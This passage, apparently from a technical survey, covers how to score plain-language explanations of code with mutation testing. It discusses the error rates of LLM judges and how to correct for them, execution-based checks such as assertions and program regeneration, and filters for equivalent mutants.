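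| Model | HumanEval, plain | HumanEval, reason | HumanEval, reason and fix | MBPP, plain | MBPP, reason | MBPP, reason and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |

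Most of the models rejected correct programs far more often than they accepted buggy ones. With the plain prompt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted 2.4% of the buggy programs in HumanEval and 6.6% of those in MBPP. Mistral Small was an exception on QuixBugs, where it accepted 40% of the buggy programs and rejected 40% of the correct ones.

Asking for a reason and a fix increased false rejections for every model in the table. Both longer prompts asked for the verdict first, so the written reason could not inform it. The request itself probably led the models to expect a fault. The result is compatible with *CodeJudgeBench*, which found a benefit from reasoning before the verdict.

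Some of these rejections may be fair. Jin and Chen point out that a requirement can have more than one plausible reading, while the correct program in the collection follows only one. But the reasons the models gave suggest most of the rejections were mistakes. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of these reasons into classes, and four classes made up 87.2%. The last column shows how such a reason might look if a model wrongly rejected "Returns the earliest position of the largest value" for `index_of_max`.

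| Class of reason | Share | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Claims faulty logic, often without an input that shows it | 48.2% | "The loop does not track the maximum correctly" |
| Adds a requirement | 14.1% | "The function should raise an error for an empty list" |
| Claims an error at a boundary | 13.2% | "The loop starts at 1, so it misses the first number" |
| Misreads the requirement | 11.7% | "The function should return the largest value" |

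Complaints about speed or style were rare, so an evaluator could ask the judge to support each rejection with an input on which the program contradicts the explanation, as Jin and Chen suggest. None of the four example reasons would pass this test if someone ran the program on the input to check it.

A model can also reject a program correctly but give the wrong reason. For programs that the models had correctly rejected, Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the models' reasons with the known bugs. The reasons described the visible symptom in more than 90% of cases, but they matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and the collection. The figures for bug type may be too low. In one example, a loop that counts digits stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The model pointed to that condition, but its answer counted as a mismatch because it described the bug as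 missing logic rather than a wrong value.

Better prompts may reduce false rejections. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) had models summarise the requirement, describe what the code does and then compare the two. GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the correct HumanEval programs with this prompt, up from 52.4% with the plain one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 78.0%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 66.5% to 62.5% on MBPP. The experiment used only correct programs, so it could not show whether the new prompt also made the models accept more buggy ones.

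Such rates are also unstable. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs in the earlier of the two papers and 26.2% in the later one. The wording of the question can also matter. In *CASCADE*, which detects wrong documentation by running tests, Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini about a Java method whose documentation wrongly said that it ignored case. The model usually answered no when asked whether there was an inconsistency, but it sometimes also answered no when asked whether the code and documentation were consistent.

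### Judges that accept false statements

Other judges have been too lenient. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, had GPT-5.3 Codex write formal specifications for programming-contest problems and then judge whether its specifications were correct. They also tested the specifications on the contest's official cases and on inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. Of the 527 specifications that compiled, 191 failed at least one test, and the model had accepted 49 of these, or 25.7%. It rejected only 26 of the 336 that passed, or 7.7%.

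One faulty specification was meant to require that two numbers share no common factor, but it only ruled out pairs of even numbers, so it allowed 3 and 6. Agarwal and colleagues did not test a different model as the judge, so it is unclear how much of the leniency came from the model judging its own work. The task also differs from judging an explanation, because the model compared a formal specification with a problem statement and saw no program.

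*CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) left the code alone and altered commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe each change to a project's code. Claude Sonnet 4 altered true messages in one of seven ways, for instance by naming the wrong file, turning "add" into "remove", claiming an extra change or giving a false purpose. After filtering, the collection contained 32,160 original messages and 19,967 altered ones. Of 700 altered messages checked by hand, 694 were indeed wrong. Six open-weight models then judged whether each message matched its code change.

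On average, the models accepted about 86% of the true messages and caught only about 64% of the altered ones. Zhang and colleagues report the reverse, with 85.95% of altered messages caught and 63.8% of true ones accepted, but their detailed results show that the two figures are swapped. For example, the 79.92% they give as gpt-oss-20B's rate on true messages is exactly its average detection rate for the seven kinds of altered message, weighted by the number of each kind. The same is true of the figures for Kimi-K2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

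False purposes were the hardest to catch. gpt-oss-20B detected 95.8% of the messages that claimed an extra change but only 52.2% of those that gave a false purpose. One message gave better monitoring as the reason for removing a debugging line, when the real purpose was to fix a bug. The change showed the removal but not the reason. A judge of code explanations will have the same trouble with a claim about why a program exists, and no mutant can show whether such a claim is true.

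The prompt again shifted the balance between accepting altered messages and rejecting true ones. When Zhang and colleagues added one true and one altered message as examples, five of the six models caught fewer altered messages, and the same five accepted more of the true ones. In contrast, rejections rose sharply after Li and Shin added a single faulty example. Examples may therefore work partly by changing how often a judge rejects messages overall, so an evaluator should include both kinds and measure both error rates afterwards.

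Llama 3.1 8B was a judge in both this experiment and Jin and Chen's. It rejected 57.3% of the correct HumanEval programs but accepted 77.9% of the altered commit messages. An evaluator cannot assume that a judge that is strict on one task will be strict on another.

### How the judge's errors change the score

The effect on an explanation's score follows from three quantities. Let *r* be the true rejection rate, *a* the probability that the judge rejects an explanation that is false of a mutant, and *b* the probability that it rejects one that is true of a mutant. A share *r* of the mutants deserve rejection, and the judge rejects a fraction *a* of these. The remaining 1 − *r* are wrong fits, and the judge rejects a fraction *b* of these by mistake. The expected observed rate is therefore

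s = ar + b(1 − r)

Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results on HumanEval with the plain prompt give *a* = 0.976 and *b* = 0.262. The explanation "Returns a position in the list" rejects one of the four mutants in the earlier example, so *r* = 0.25. The observed rate would average 0.976 × 0.25 + 0.262 × 0.75, or 0.44. The table repeats the calculation for other judges and for explanations that truly reject 75% or 100% of the mutants.

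| Judge and task | *a* | *b* | Observed if *r* = 25% | Observed if *r* = 75% | Observed if *r* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, HumanEval | 97.6% | 26.2% | 44% | 80% | 98% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, MBPP | 93.4% | 58.5% | 67% | 85% | 93% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, specifications | 74.3% | 7.7% | 24% | 58% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, commit messages | 22.1% | 11.9% | 14% | 20% | 22% |

A strict judge makes vague explanations look much better than they are, while a lenient one mainly lowers the scores of specific ones. Both kinds of error also shrink the difference between two explanations' scores, multiplying it by *a* − *b*. A true gap of 50 points becomes 36 with the first judge in the table and 5 with the last.

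Wrong verdicts affect the truth check more directly, because it depends on a single verdict. With *b* = 0.262, about a quarter of true explanations would fail it and receive no score. Each explanation needs only one truth check but many verdicts on mutants, so it makes sense to have a person do the truth check, or at least review the failures.

If the evaluator knows *a* and *b*, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

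r = (s − b) / (a − b)

For an observed rate of 0.44, this gives 0.18 / 0.71, or about 0.25. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges. To estimate *a* and *b*, people label a sample of cases and the evaluator compares the model's verdicts with theirs. For mutation testing, the sample has to include both mutants that the explanation fits and mutants that it does not.

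The correction makes the result less certain, because it divides the sampling error by *a* − *b* and adds the error in the estimates of *a* and *b*. Suppose people have labelled 100 cases of each kind. An observed 44% from 20 mutants then becomes 25%, with a margin of about 32 points either way by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. With 1,000 mutants spread over many explanations, the margin is about 10 points, or more if verdicts on the same function tend to be wrong together. The correction is therefore better suited to an average over many explanations than to the score of a single one.

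### When the error rates differ between explanations

The correction assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for every explanation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists the same assumption as a limitation. That study used 164 labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether the two peer-review comments in each of 65,704 pairs were similar.

There are good reasons to doubt it for explanations. A judge may be more likely to find fault with a long explanation than a short one, or to accept one written in its own style. Error rates from artificial examples may also not carry over to ordinary text. *DocPrism* (2025), a tool for finding wrong documentation, was right about 78% of the mismatches it flagged in artificially paired code and documentation, but 58% of those it flagged in Java code with its own documentation. Part of that drop could come from a smaller share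 of mismatches in the second set, which lowers this figure even if *a* and *b* stay the same.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly unequal error rates can distort a comparison. Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (*a* − *b* = 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38). A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points.

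A shared correction cannot fix a wrong ranking, because it shifts and stretches every score in the same way. As long as *a* is greater than *b*, the explanation that was ahead stays ahead, usually by a wider margin. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty in Fiedler's example, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting *a* − *b* for each model and making a weaker claim when it is small or differs between models. An evaluator who compares explanations from two writers should do the same for each writer.

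The truth check also violates the assumption. A judge that misreads an explanation may wrongly reject it for both the original program and mutants that differ by one sign. The truth check removes many of these explanations, so the judge's false rejection rate *b* is probably lower on the rest. Suppose *b* is 0.262 over all explanations but 0.10 over those that pass. An explanation with a true rejection rate of 25% would have an observed rate of about 32%, and correcting it with *b* = 0.262 would lower it to 8%. The evaluator should estimate the error rates only on explanations that have passed the truth check.

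### Why the judge should see one program at a time

If the judge sees the original next to the mutant, it can find the difference more easily, but it may judge whether the two programs behave alike instead of whether the explanation fits the mutant. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) tested models on whether programs behave alike, and its approach was right for 91% to 95% of the Java mutants from the three most common operators. A judge that answered only that question, and answered it perfectly, would reject every non-equivalent mutant, so even the explanation "Returns a position in the list" would score 100%.

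The explanation "Returns the position of a largest value" is true of both m1 and the original. But a judge shown both programs could easily call it false for m1, because m1 has `>=` where the original has `>`. Li and Shin avoided this problem by giving the model only the description and one program. An earlier experiment they discuss had shown ChatGPT both programs and asked if they were equivalent.

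The evaluator could instead ask the judge whether the explanation better describes the original program or the mutant. That forces a choice even when the explanation fits both equally well. If the judge guesses in those cases, half of them will count as rejections of the mutant, and a true rejection rate of 25% will look like 62.5%.

Comparison does help when the goal is to compare. *CriterAlign* (2026) tried to predict which of two pieces of code people would prefer. One method was right at most 55.0% of the time when it scored each piece separately, and 61.8% when it compared them on each criterion. But a model's skill at one format is a poor guide to its skill at the other. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests judges of mathematical proofs, one model scored 36.4% when it rated proofs one at a time and 0.8% when it compared two and had to pick the same one in either order. Another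 rose from 18.9% to 32.0%. An evaluator therefore cannot use *a* and *b* measured in one format to correct scores from the other.

It is safer to give the judge one program per session and to mix originals with mutants without labeling them. Labeling a program as a mutant could bias the judge toward finding a mismatch before it reads any code. Showing the original and mutant side by side is still useful earlier, when the evaluator is removing equivalent mutants and no explanation is involved.

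## Checking the fit by running code

To judge whether an explanation fits a program, a model has to work out what the program does, and it often gets this wrong. Running the program removes that source of error. A person or a model still has to turn the explanation into something a computer can compare with the run, such as a predicted output, a set of assertions or a second program.

### Predicting the output

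The evaluator runs the original program and the mutant on many inputs until it finds a distinguishing input, one for which their outputs differ. A reader, either a person or a model, then uses the explanation to predict the output for that input without seeing either program. The computer compares the prediction with the two recorded outputs.

For the list 3, 7, 7, `index_of_max` returns 1 and m1 returns 2. A reader who has only the explanation "Returns the index of the largest element" cannot tell which result is correct, because both positions hold a 7. The explanation "Returns the index of the first largest element" implies that the answer is 1, so it is false of m1.

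The reader should list every output that the explanation allows. If allowed only one answer, the reader will probably give 1 even with the vaguer explanation, because Python's `xs.index(max(xs))` returns the first match. The evaluator would then wrongly credit the explanation with ruling out m1.

| List | Original | m1 | m2 | m3 | m5 | Allowed by "index of the largest element" | Allowed by "index of the first largest element" |
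|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Two predictions per explanation are enough to cover all four mutants. A single list can't cover them all, because m1 differs from the original only when the largest value occurs more than once, and m5 differs only when the last number is larger than all the others, which can't both be true of the same list.

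If an explanation rules out a mutant's output on even one input, it is false of that mutant. An explanation that fits the mutant on one input may still fail on another. For example, a program that always returns the last position gives 2 for 3, 7, 7, which "index of the largest element" allows, but it gives 1 for 7, 3, which the explanation rules out. The evaluator should therefore try several distinguishing inputs before recording a wrong fit.

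Readers also make mistakes unrelated to the explanation. Someone who counts positions from 1 would answer 2 for the first 7 in the list, which is also m1's output. Short inputs and a reminder that Python counts from 0 prevent some of these mistakes. When Eghbali and colleagues had a model predict 480 outputs from documentation, they used only tests the model could already answer from the code itself.

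*Explain in Plain Language Questions with Indic Languages* (2024) describes a classroom exercise called the "Refute" question. Students see some code and a task that it fails to perform, and they choose an input that demonstrates the failure. An evaluator could similarly give a reader the explanation and a mutant, ask for an input on which the mutant doesn't do what the explanation says, and run the mutant on that input.

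### Turning claims into assertions

An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a condition is false. "Returns the earliest position of the largest value" could become:

```python
r = index_of_max(xs)
assert xs[r] == max(xs)
assert all(xs[i] < xs[r] for i in range(r))
```

The first assertion requires the value at the returned position to be the largest, and the second requires every earlier value to be smaller. On the input 3, 7, 7, the original code passes both. Mutant m1 returns position 2 and fails the second assertion, because the 7 at position 1 is not smaller. Once the assertions are written, the computer can run them on any number of mutants with almost no further work.

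*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) applied a truth check and a rejection rate to model-written assertions, and counted a mutant as caught by a set of assertions if at least one of them caught it. It graded the translation from description to assertions and assumed the description was correct. To grade an explanation, the evaluator has to trust the translation instead.

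That trust can be misplaced, even with the two assertions above. A mutant that ends with `return best - len(xs)` passes both on every list. For 3, 7, 7 it returns −2, which Python treats as a position counted from the end, and `range(-2)` is empty, so the second assertion checks nothing. Few readers of the English sentence would expect −2. The condition that the position can't be negative was so obvious that it was left out of the sentence, and the translation lost it. Adding `assert r >= 0` restores it.

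A translation can also be stricter than the explanation. A model might turn "Returns the index of the largest element" into `assert r == xs.index(max(xs))`, which adds a rule for ties and makes the explanation look more specific than it is. If the model can see the original code, it may copy the rule from the code, so the evaluator should give it only the explanation and the function's inputs.

Claims about a program's method or purpose do not constrain its output, so the evaluator should report them as untested. When an assertion fails on the original program, someone has to check that it matches the sentence it came from before concluding that the explanation is wrong.

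### Comparing documentation with recorded behaviour

Assertions can also come from the program. *METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) used EvoSuite, an automatic test generator for Java, to run methods and record their outputs as assertions. One mutated method, meant to extract a package name, dropped the first letter, so EvoSuite recorded "ine" instead of "line" for the input "line.separator". *METAMON* then gave GPT-3.5 the documentation and the test, but not the method's code, and had it label the assertion correct, incorrect or undecidable.

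The model answered five times about each assertion and five times about its negation, which should get the opposite label. METAMON combined the ten answers into a score from −1 (inconsistent with the documentation) to 1 (consistent). Without the negated questions, a negative score was no better than chance at identifying a wrong assertion.

The experiment used documented methods from five Java projects. Half of the 9,482 assertions recorded behaviour that a mutation had changed, and the original program passed the other half. When METAMON flagged every assertion with a negative score, 72.2% of the flagged assertions recorded changed behaviour (precision), and it caught 48.0% of all such assertions (recall). Flagging only scores of −0.4 or below raised precision to 92.6% but cut recall to 19.9%.

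Running the code here narrows the question to whether one output agrees with one text, but a model still has to judge that, and GPT-3.5 sometimes got it wrong. It mistakenly gave 21 assertions of changed behaviour a score of at least 0.8. Lee and colleagues attribute 16 of these mistakes to poor reasoning, such as taking 1/2 to be less than 1/3. GPT-4 did better on those cases.

The recall figure probably understates how well the approach works, because it counts every changed output as contradicting the documentation. One method's documentation describes it as escaping special characters but does not list them, so a reader could not tell whether a particular output was wrong. "Undecidable" would be the right answer there, and it would be useful for evaluating explanations because it points to a wrong fit. Kiecker and colleagues similarly criticize the data because many bugs in the collection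 do not change the documented behaviour, and artificial mutants can be nonsensical code that nobody would write.

### Writing the program again from its explanation

Regeneration tests the whole explanation at once. A model writes a new program from the explanation, and the computer runs the original program's tests on the new one.

Smith and Zilles (2023), in *Code Generation Based Grading*, graded exam answers in which introductory programming students explained short pieces of code in plain English. GPT-4 turned each answer into a function, and the answer passed if the function passed all the instructor's tests. Across 6,380 answers to 42 questions, agreement with human graders was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58. Generating five functions per answer and taking a majority vote gave the same kappa.

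Most disagreements were over answers that people marked wrong but that passed when GPT-4 turned them into code. Often these answers passed because they described the function line by line. *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (2025) still reports this limitation. Some good answers failed because they referred to variables by name. For example, one function returned the part of a list or string between two values, `y` and `z`. Given the answer "return the substring that is in between y and z", GPT-4 wrote code that looked for the letters y and z, but a person who could see the original function would have understood the answer.

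In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) had the same model describe each program and write new code from the description. They sampled three descriptions of each program, none longer than 128 characters, and one new program from each description. Round-trip correctness is the average share of these new programs that pass the original's tests.

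They also measured how much the description contributed, by repeating the second step with a placeholder that told the model only to implement something:

lift = pass rate with the description − pass rate with the placeholder

The table gives results on HumanEval in per cent. The placeholder column follows from the other figures.

| Model | Code from human-written descriptions | Round trip | Placeholder only | Lift |
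|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | 8.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3 | 31.7 | 11.0 | 20.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 63.4 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6 | 40.2 | 9.8 | 30.4 |

Round-trip correctness correlated strongly with the standard score in the first column (0.96 over seven models), so it is a reasonable test of models. It is a much weaker test of descriptions. Gemini Nano 2 passed 18.9% of the time with its own descriptions and 15.2% without any, so most of its success did not depend on them. HumanEval's function names, such as `is_palindrome`, often reveal the task. On 5,961 pieces of code from 58 open-source projects, where the surrounding code revealed less, descriptions raised the pass rate by 7.0 points for Gemini Nano 2 and 21.5 for Gemini Pro.

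An evaluator should hide informative names and subtract the pass rate for a placeholder explanation from the pass rate for the explanation being tested. Given only the name `index_of_max`, a model would probably write the right function without an explanation.

Later work has adapted the round trip for other purposes. Hamidi and colleagues treat its failures as a source of mutants. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) leaves out the natural-language step and requires models to invert an operation exactly, so it does not test explanations.

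### How a generator fills the gaps

A regenerated program represents only one reading of the explanation. A model given "Returns the index of the largest element" will usually write code that returns the first position where that element occurs, so the explanation passes the check for `index_of_max` although it is also true of m1.

Suppose instead that m1 were the original and had the same explanation. The model would write the same code, which would now fail on 3, 7, 7. The explanation is true of both programs and equally vague about both, but it passes for one and fails for the other because the result depends on whether the program follows the usual convention.

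*CASCADE*, the tool that Kiecker and colleagues built to find faulty documentation, shows the same effect in practice. It combines assertions with regeneration:

1. A model lists the behaviours that the documentation describes and writes a test for each.
2. The computer runs the tests on the existing code. If none fails, the tool reports nothing.
3. If a test fails, the model writes a new version of the method from the documentation, and the computer runs the same tests on it.
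4. The tool reports a fault if at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse.

Kiecker and colleagues tried it on 71 Java methods whose developers had later corrected the documentation, together with the corrected versions. The tests alone found 59% of the faults, and 60% of the alarms were correct. Adding regeneration raised the share of correct alarms to 88% but reduced the share of faults found to 21%. When nine in ten methods had sound documentation, which is closer to ordinary projects, the share of correct alarms fell to 39%.

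Both false alarms in the balanced experiment occurred where the documentation left something unspecified and the model made the same wrong assumption about it in the tests and the code it generated. When one model generates both, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the documentation determined the answer.

An unusual program can make this habit useful to the evaluator. In a Rust finance library, a function that sets a value returns the difference between the old and new values, but its documentation did not mention this. The model wrote its tests as if the function returned the new value, so they failed and revealed the omission. If the function had returned the new value, the same incomplete documentation would have passed.

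Asking the model to list its assumptions may help. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) has a model write code and list the design choices that the request did not state. For "Returns the index of the largest element", an entry such as "ties go to the first position" would reveal that the description does not cover ties, even though the code passes every test. The model may omit an assumption it made, so an empty list is only weak evidence that the description is complete.

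Khatib and colleagues considered but rejected regeneration for their experiments. Many of their mutants changed a single comparison sign or return value, and the researchers expected the noise from writing a whole new program to hide whether the summary had captured such a small change. The HumanEval figures support this concern for models of that period. Even when working from human-written descriptions, the best model in the table failed about a quarter of the time, so a failed test could mean either a bad summary or bad code.

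Comparing outputs on distinguishing inputs reduces this noise. Given 3, 7, 7, a regenerated program can return 1 like the original, 2 like m1, or something else, which the evaluator can set aside as a probable coding error. Better generators also make fewer such errors, but they may choose the conventional reading even more consistently, so they do not eliminate gap-filling.

### When the comparison is exact

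Tests can show that two programs differ but can rarely prove that they are equivalent. A computer can decide equivalence for a narrow class of objects called regular languages. A formal language is a set of strings, such as all strings of a's and b's that contain "aaa", and it is regular if a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise it. A standard algorithm decides whether two regular expressions describe the same language and, if they do not, finds a string that belongs to only one of the two languages. It can also decide whether one language contains the other, which is the condition P ⊆ E for a true explanation.

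In *NILE*, Kneisel, Schmellenkamp and colleagues (2026) applied this to 2,280 students' descriptions of six regular languages and five context-free ones, a broader class for which no general algorithm can decide equivalence. They removed 240 unusable descriptions. The model gpt-oss-120b either compared each student's description directly with the instructor's or translated it into a formal notation for an algorithm to check. The notations were regular expressions or grammars, and NILE, a notation the team designed to follow the wording of natural descriptions. The table shows how often the resulting verdicts were right.

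| Method | Regular languages | Context-free languages |
|---|---|---|
| Model compares the descriptions | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| Regular expression or grammar | 98.5% | 85.6% |
| NILE | 98.2% | 91.0% |

For regular languages, translation cut the error rate from 4.3% to 1.5%. For context-free languages, it did worse than direct comparison because the model often wrote a wrong or invalid translation. Adding two more examples to the prompt raised NILE's score on context-free languages to 96.5%.

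A verdict can also be right when the translation is wrong. One exercise concerned strings with an even number of a's followed by an odd number of b's. Of the 78 incorrect descriptions, the model translated only five into regular expressions that matched what the student had written. All 78 verdicts were still right, because the mistranslations also differed from the correct language. A distinguishing string from such a translation could lead the student to look for a mistake they had not made.

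NILE makes mistakes easier to trace to a phrase. In NILE, "three a's" and "three consecutive a's" are visibly different expressions, so a teaching tool could ask the student which they meant. The model's NILE translations were correct and followed the student's wording in 85.4% of cases, compared with 24.2% for regular expressions and grammars.

An exact algorithm doesn't remove ambiguity, because it compares only the reading that the translator chose. Kneisel and colleagues found 222 descriptions that could mean either the right language or a wrong one, and they accepted either verdict for them. Such descriptions are ambiguous in the same way as "index of the largest element".

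### What each method can miss and what it costs

| Method | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting outputs | Differences on inputs that nobody asked about; gaps that the reader fills by guessing | One prediction per explanation and input, which serves every mutant |
| Assertions from the explanation | Claims about purpose or method; conditions that the translation drops or adds | One translation per explanation and a check of failures on the original; further mutants are almost free |
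| Recorded behaviour (METAMON) | Contradictions that the model calls correct or undecidable | A generated test and ten model answers per assertion |
| Regenerating the program | Gaps that the model fills with the usual implementation | At least one new program per explanation, and a good test suite; Eghbali and colleagues needed 33.8 seconds and about $0.009 per function with a small model, including rewriting the documentation |
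| Exact comparison of regular languages | Mistranslations and readings that the translator did not choose | One translation per description; unavailable for most programs |

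## Equivalent and nearly equivalent mutants as a source of false penalties

Mutant m4, whose loop starts at 0 instead of 1, returns the same position as `index_of_max` for every list, so any true statement about what the original returns is also true of m4. If an evaluator forgets to remove m4, the explanation "Returns the earliest position of the largest value" scores 4/5 instead of 4/4, even though it fully specifies the output.

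Suppose a share *e* of the mutants are equivalent and an explanation rejects a share *r* of the others. Its observed rate is then

s = r(1 − e)

and even a perfect explanation cannot score above 1 − *e*. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants are equivalent, which would put the ceiling somewhere between 96% and 61%.

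This does little harm to the ranking within one program, because the score of every true explanation of the output falls by the same proportion. With m4 left in, the three true explanations scored earlier fall from 25%, 75% and 100% to 20%, 60% and 80%. Equivalent mutants distort comparisons between programs much more. An explanation that rejects 70% of the real mutants scores 67% on a program with few equivalents (*e* = 4%), while a perfect explanation scores only 61% on a program with many (*e* = 39%).

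Equivalent mutants can also raise the scores of explanations that contain false details. A true description of the output always fits m4 too, so a writer who wants the fifth point has to say something else. "Returns the earliest position of the largest value, ignoring the first number" is false, since the function returns 0 for the list 9, 3, 3. But a careless judge might accept it for the original, whose loop starts at 1, and reject it for m4, whose loop starts at 0. The false explanation would then score 5/5 and the true one 4/5.

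### Why no filter can find them all

No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, even when the two differ only in a single constant. The following function shows why. Let `Q` be any program, and let `finishes(Q, n)` run `Q` for `n` steps and report whether it has stopped.

```python
def f(n):
    if finishes(Q, n):
        return 0
    return 0
```

The function always returns 0. A mutation operator for literals can change the first 0 to 1, and the mutant then returns 1 for some `n` if and only if `Q` eventually stops. A procedure that could always determine whether such a mutant is equivalent could therefore determine whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

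Many individual cases are still easy, as m4 was. The practical filters handle some of the easy cases and leave others undecided.

### Compilers and fixed rules

Compilers often simplify source code as they translate it into machine instructions. Papadakis, Jia and colleagues used this simplification to detect equivalent mutants, in a technique they called trivial compiler equivalence. The evaluator compiles the original and the mutant, and discards the mutant if the results are identical. Comparing the compiled mutants with each other also finds duplicates. Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues extended the work from C to Java and report that the technique removes a large portion of all mutants.

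Identical machine code behaves identically, so this filter should never remove a mutant that behaves differently from the original. But it misses equivalent mutants that the compiler does not simplify to the same form as the original. Python's standard compiler, for example, keeps the different starting values of the two loops, so the filter would miss m4.

Another approach is to avoid making equivalent mutants. In *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) examined mutants of real Java programs by hand and found that a number of the equivalent ones follow simple patterns (also explained in UW PLSE's 2025 blog post, *equivalent mutant suppression in java programs*). They turned these patterns into quick checks of the source code and added them to the mutation tool Major, which now skips such mutants.

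Le-Cong and colleagues used these checks when they scored formal specifications, but the specifications that people had judged complete still averaged 0.91 rather than 1. Equivalent mutants that the checks missed could explain part of the gap, although the human judges may also have overlooked real omissions.

### Models that classify mutants

A model can also learn to recognise equivalent mutants from examples. In *Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection*, Tian, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this on 3,302 pairs of Java methods, each made up of an original and its mutant. Earlier work had tried ChatGPT on only 200 mutants. The 2026 extension, *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, added three newer models and 1,088 pairs in C.

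The researchers trained on half the pairs in each language and tested on the other half. They report F1, a single number that combines precision and recall, averaged over the equivalent and non-equivalent classes. The counts in the table follow from the published precision and recall.

| Model | F1, Java | Equivalents found, of 249 | Others wrongly flagged, of 1,401 | F1, C | Equivalents found, of 453 | Others wrongly flagged, of 91 |
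|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXCoder, fine-tuned | 86.58% | 160 | 9 | 88.45% | 424 | 9 |
| CodeT5+, fine-tuned | 85.59% | 169 | 32 | 91.57% | 438 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 82.31% | 136 | 10 | 88.79% | 432 | 14 |
| GPT-4, prompt only | 53.61% | 23 | 24 | 19.41% | 23 | 2 |

UniXCoder is small by current standards, with 110 million parameters, and takes about 0.04 seconds per Java pair. If an evaluator removed every Java mutant that UniXCoder flagged, the share of equivalent mutants would fall from 15% to 6%, and the maximum score for a perfect explanation would rise from 85% to 94%. The filter would also remove nine useful mutants out of 1,401.

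Results on new code might be worse, because there were only 19 Java and 18 C programs and the researchers split the pairs at random, so mutants of the same program could appear in both halves. The C collection is also unusual because 83% of its mutants are equivalent. A classifier that called every C mutant equivalent would have an F1 of about 45%. GPT-4 scored far lower because it almost never called a mutant equivalent.

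The GPT-4 figures are weak evidence of what current models can do, because they come from a 2023 version that was prompted to answer only yes or no. The researchers leave reasoning models to future work.

Training on both languages together raised the average F1 of the 12 fine-tuned models from 80.2% to 83.2% on Java and from 77.1% to 79.6% on C. Models trained to answer the written question gained the most. Models that classify a numerical representation of the code did slightly worse on average, but one of them, GraphCodeBERT, had the best result in each language (87.64% on Java and 92.76% on C). These results do not show that a classifier works on a language missing from its training, and the researchers did not test Python.

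In the same comparison, the compiler filter had an F1 of only 10% on C and at most 51% on Java, mainly because the researchers counted every pair that failed to compile as a mistake. When they counted those pairs as non-equivalent instead, every mutant the filter flagged was equivalent. They suggest running the compiler first and using a model for the harder cases.

The classifiers' mistakes matter for explanations because some involve the kind of change that made m1. Of 129 mistakes that one of the researchers sorted, 33 involved replacing a comparison operator with another that holds for some of the same values. In one, collision-avoidance code required the vertical separation to be at least a minimum, the mutant required it to equal that minimum, and the model classified the two versions as equivalent.

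### Keeping only mutants that fail a test

A stricter rule is to keep a mutant only if it has been shown to differ from the original program on some input. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used this rule in *Honesty Is a Race* to build a collection of buggy programs for training models. They made single changes to the reference solutions of 974 short Python problems, such as swapping a comparison sign or shifting a constant by one. They kept a mutant only if it failed at least one hidden test and the reference solution passed them all, which left 7,358 mutants from 726 problems.

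One function returns the `n`th term of an arithmetic progression with first term `a` and constant step `d`. The original computes `a + (n - 1) * d`, and the mutant computes `a + (n - 2) * d`. When `a` is 1, `n` is 5 and `d` is 2, the original returns 9 and the mutant returns 7. Running both programs on this distinguishing input confirms that the mutant is not equivalent.

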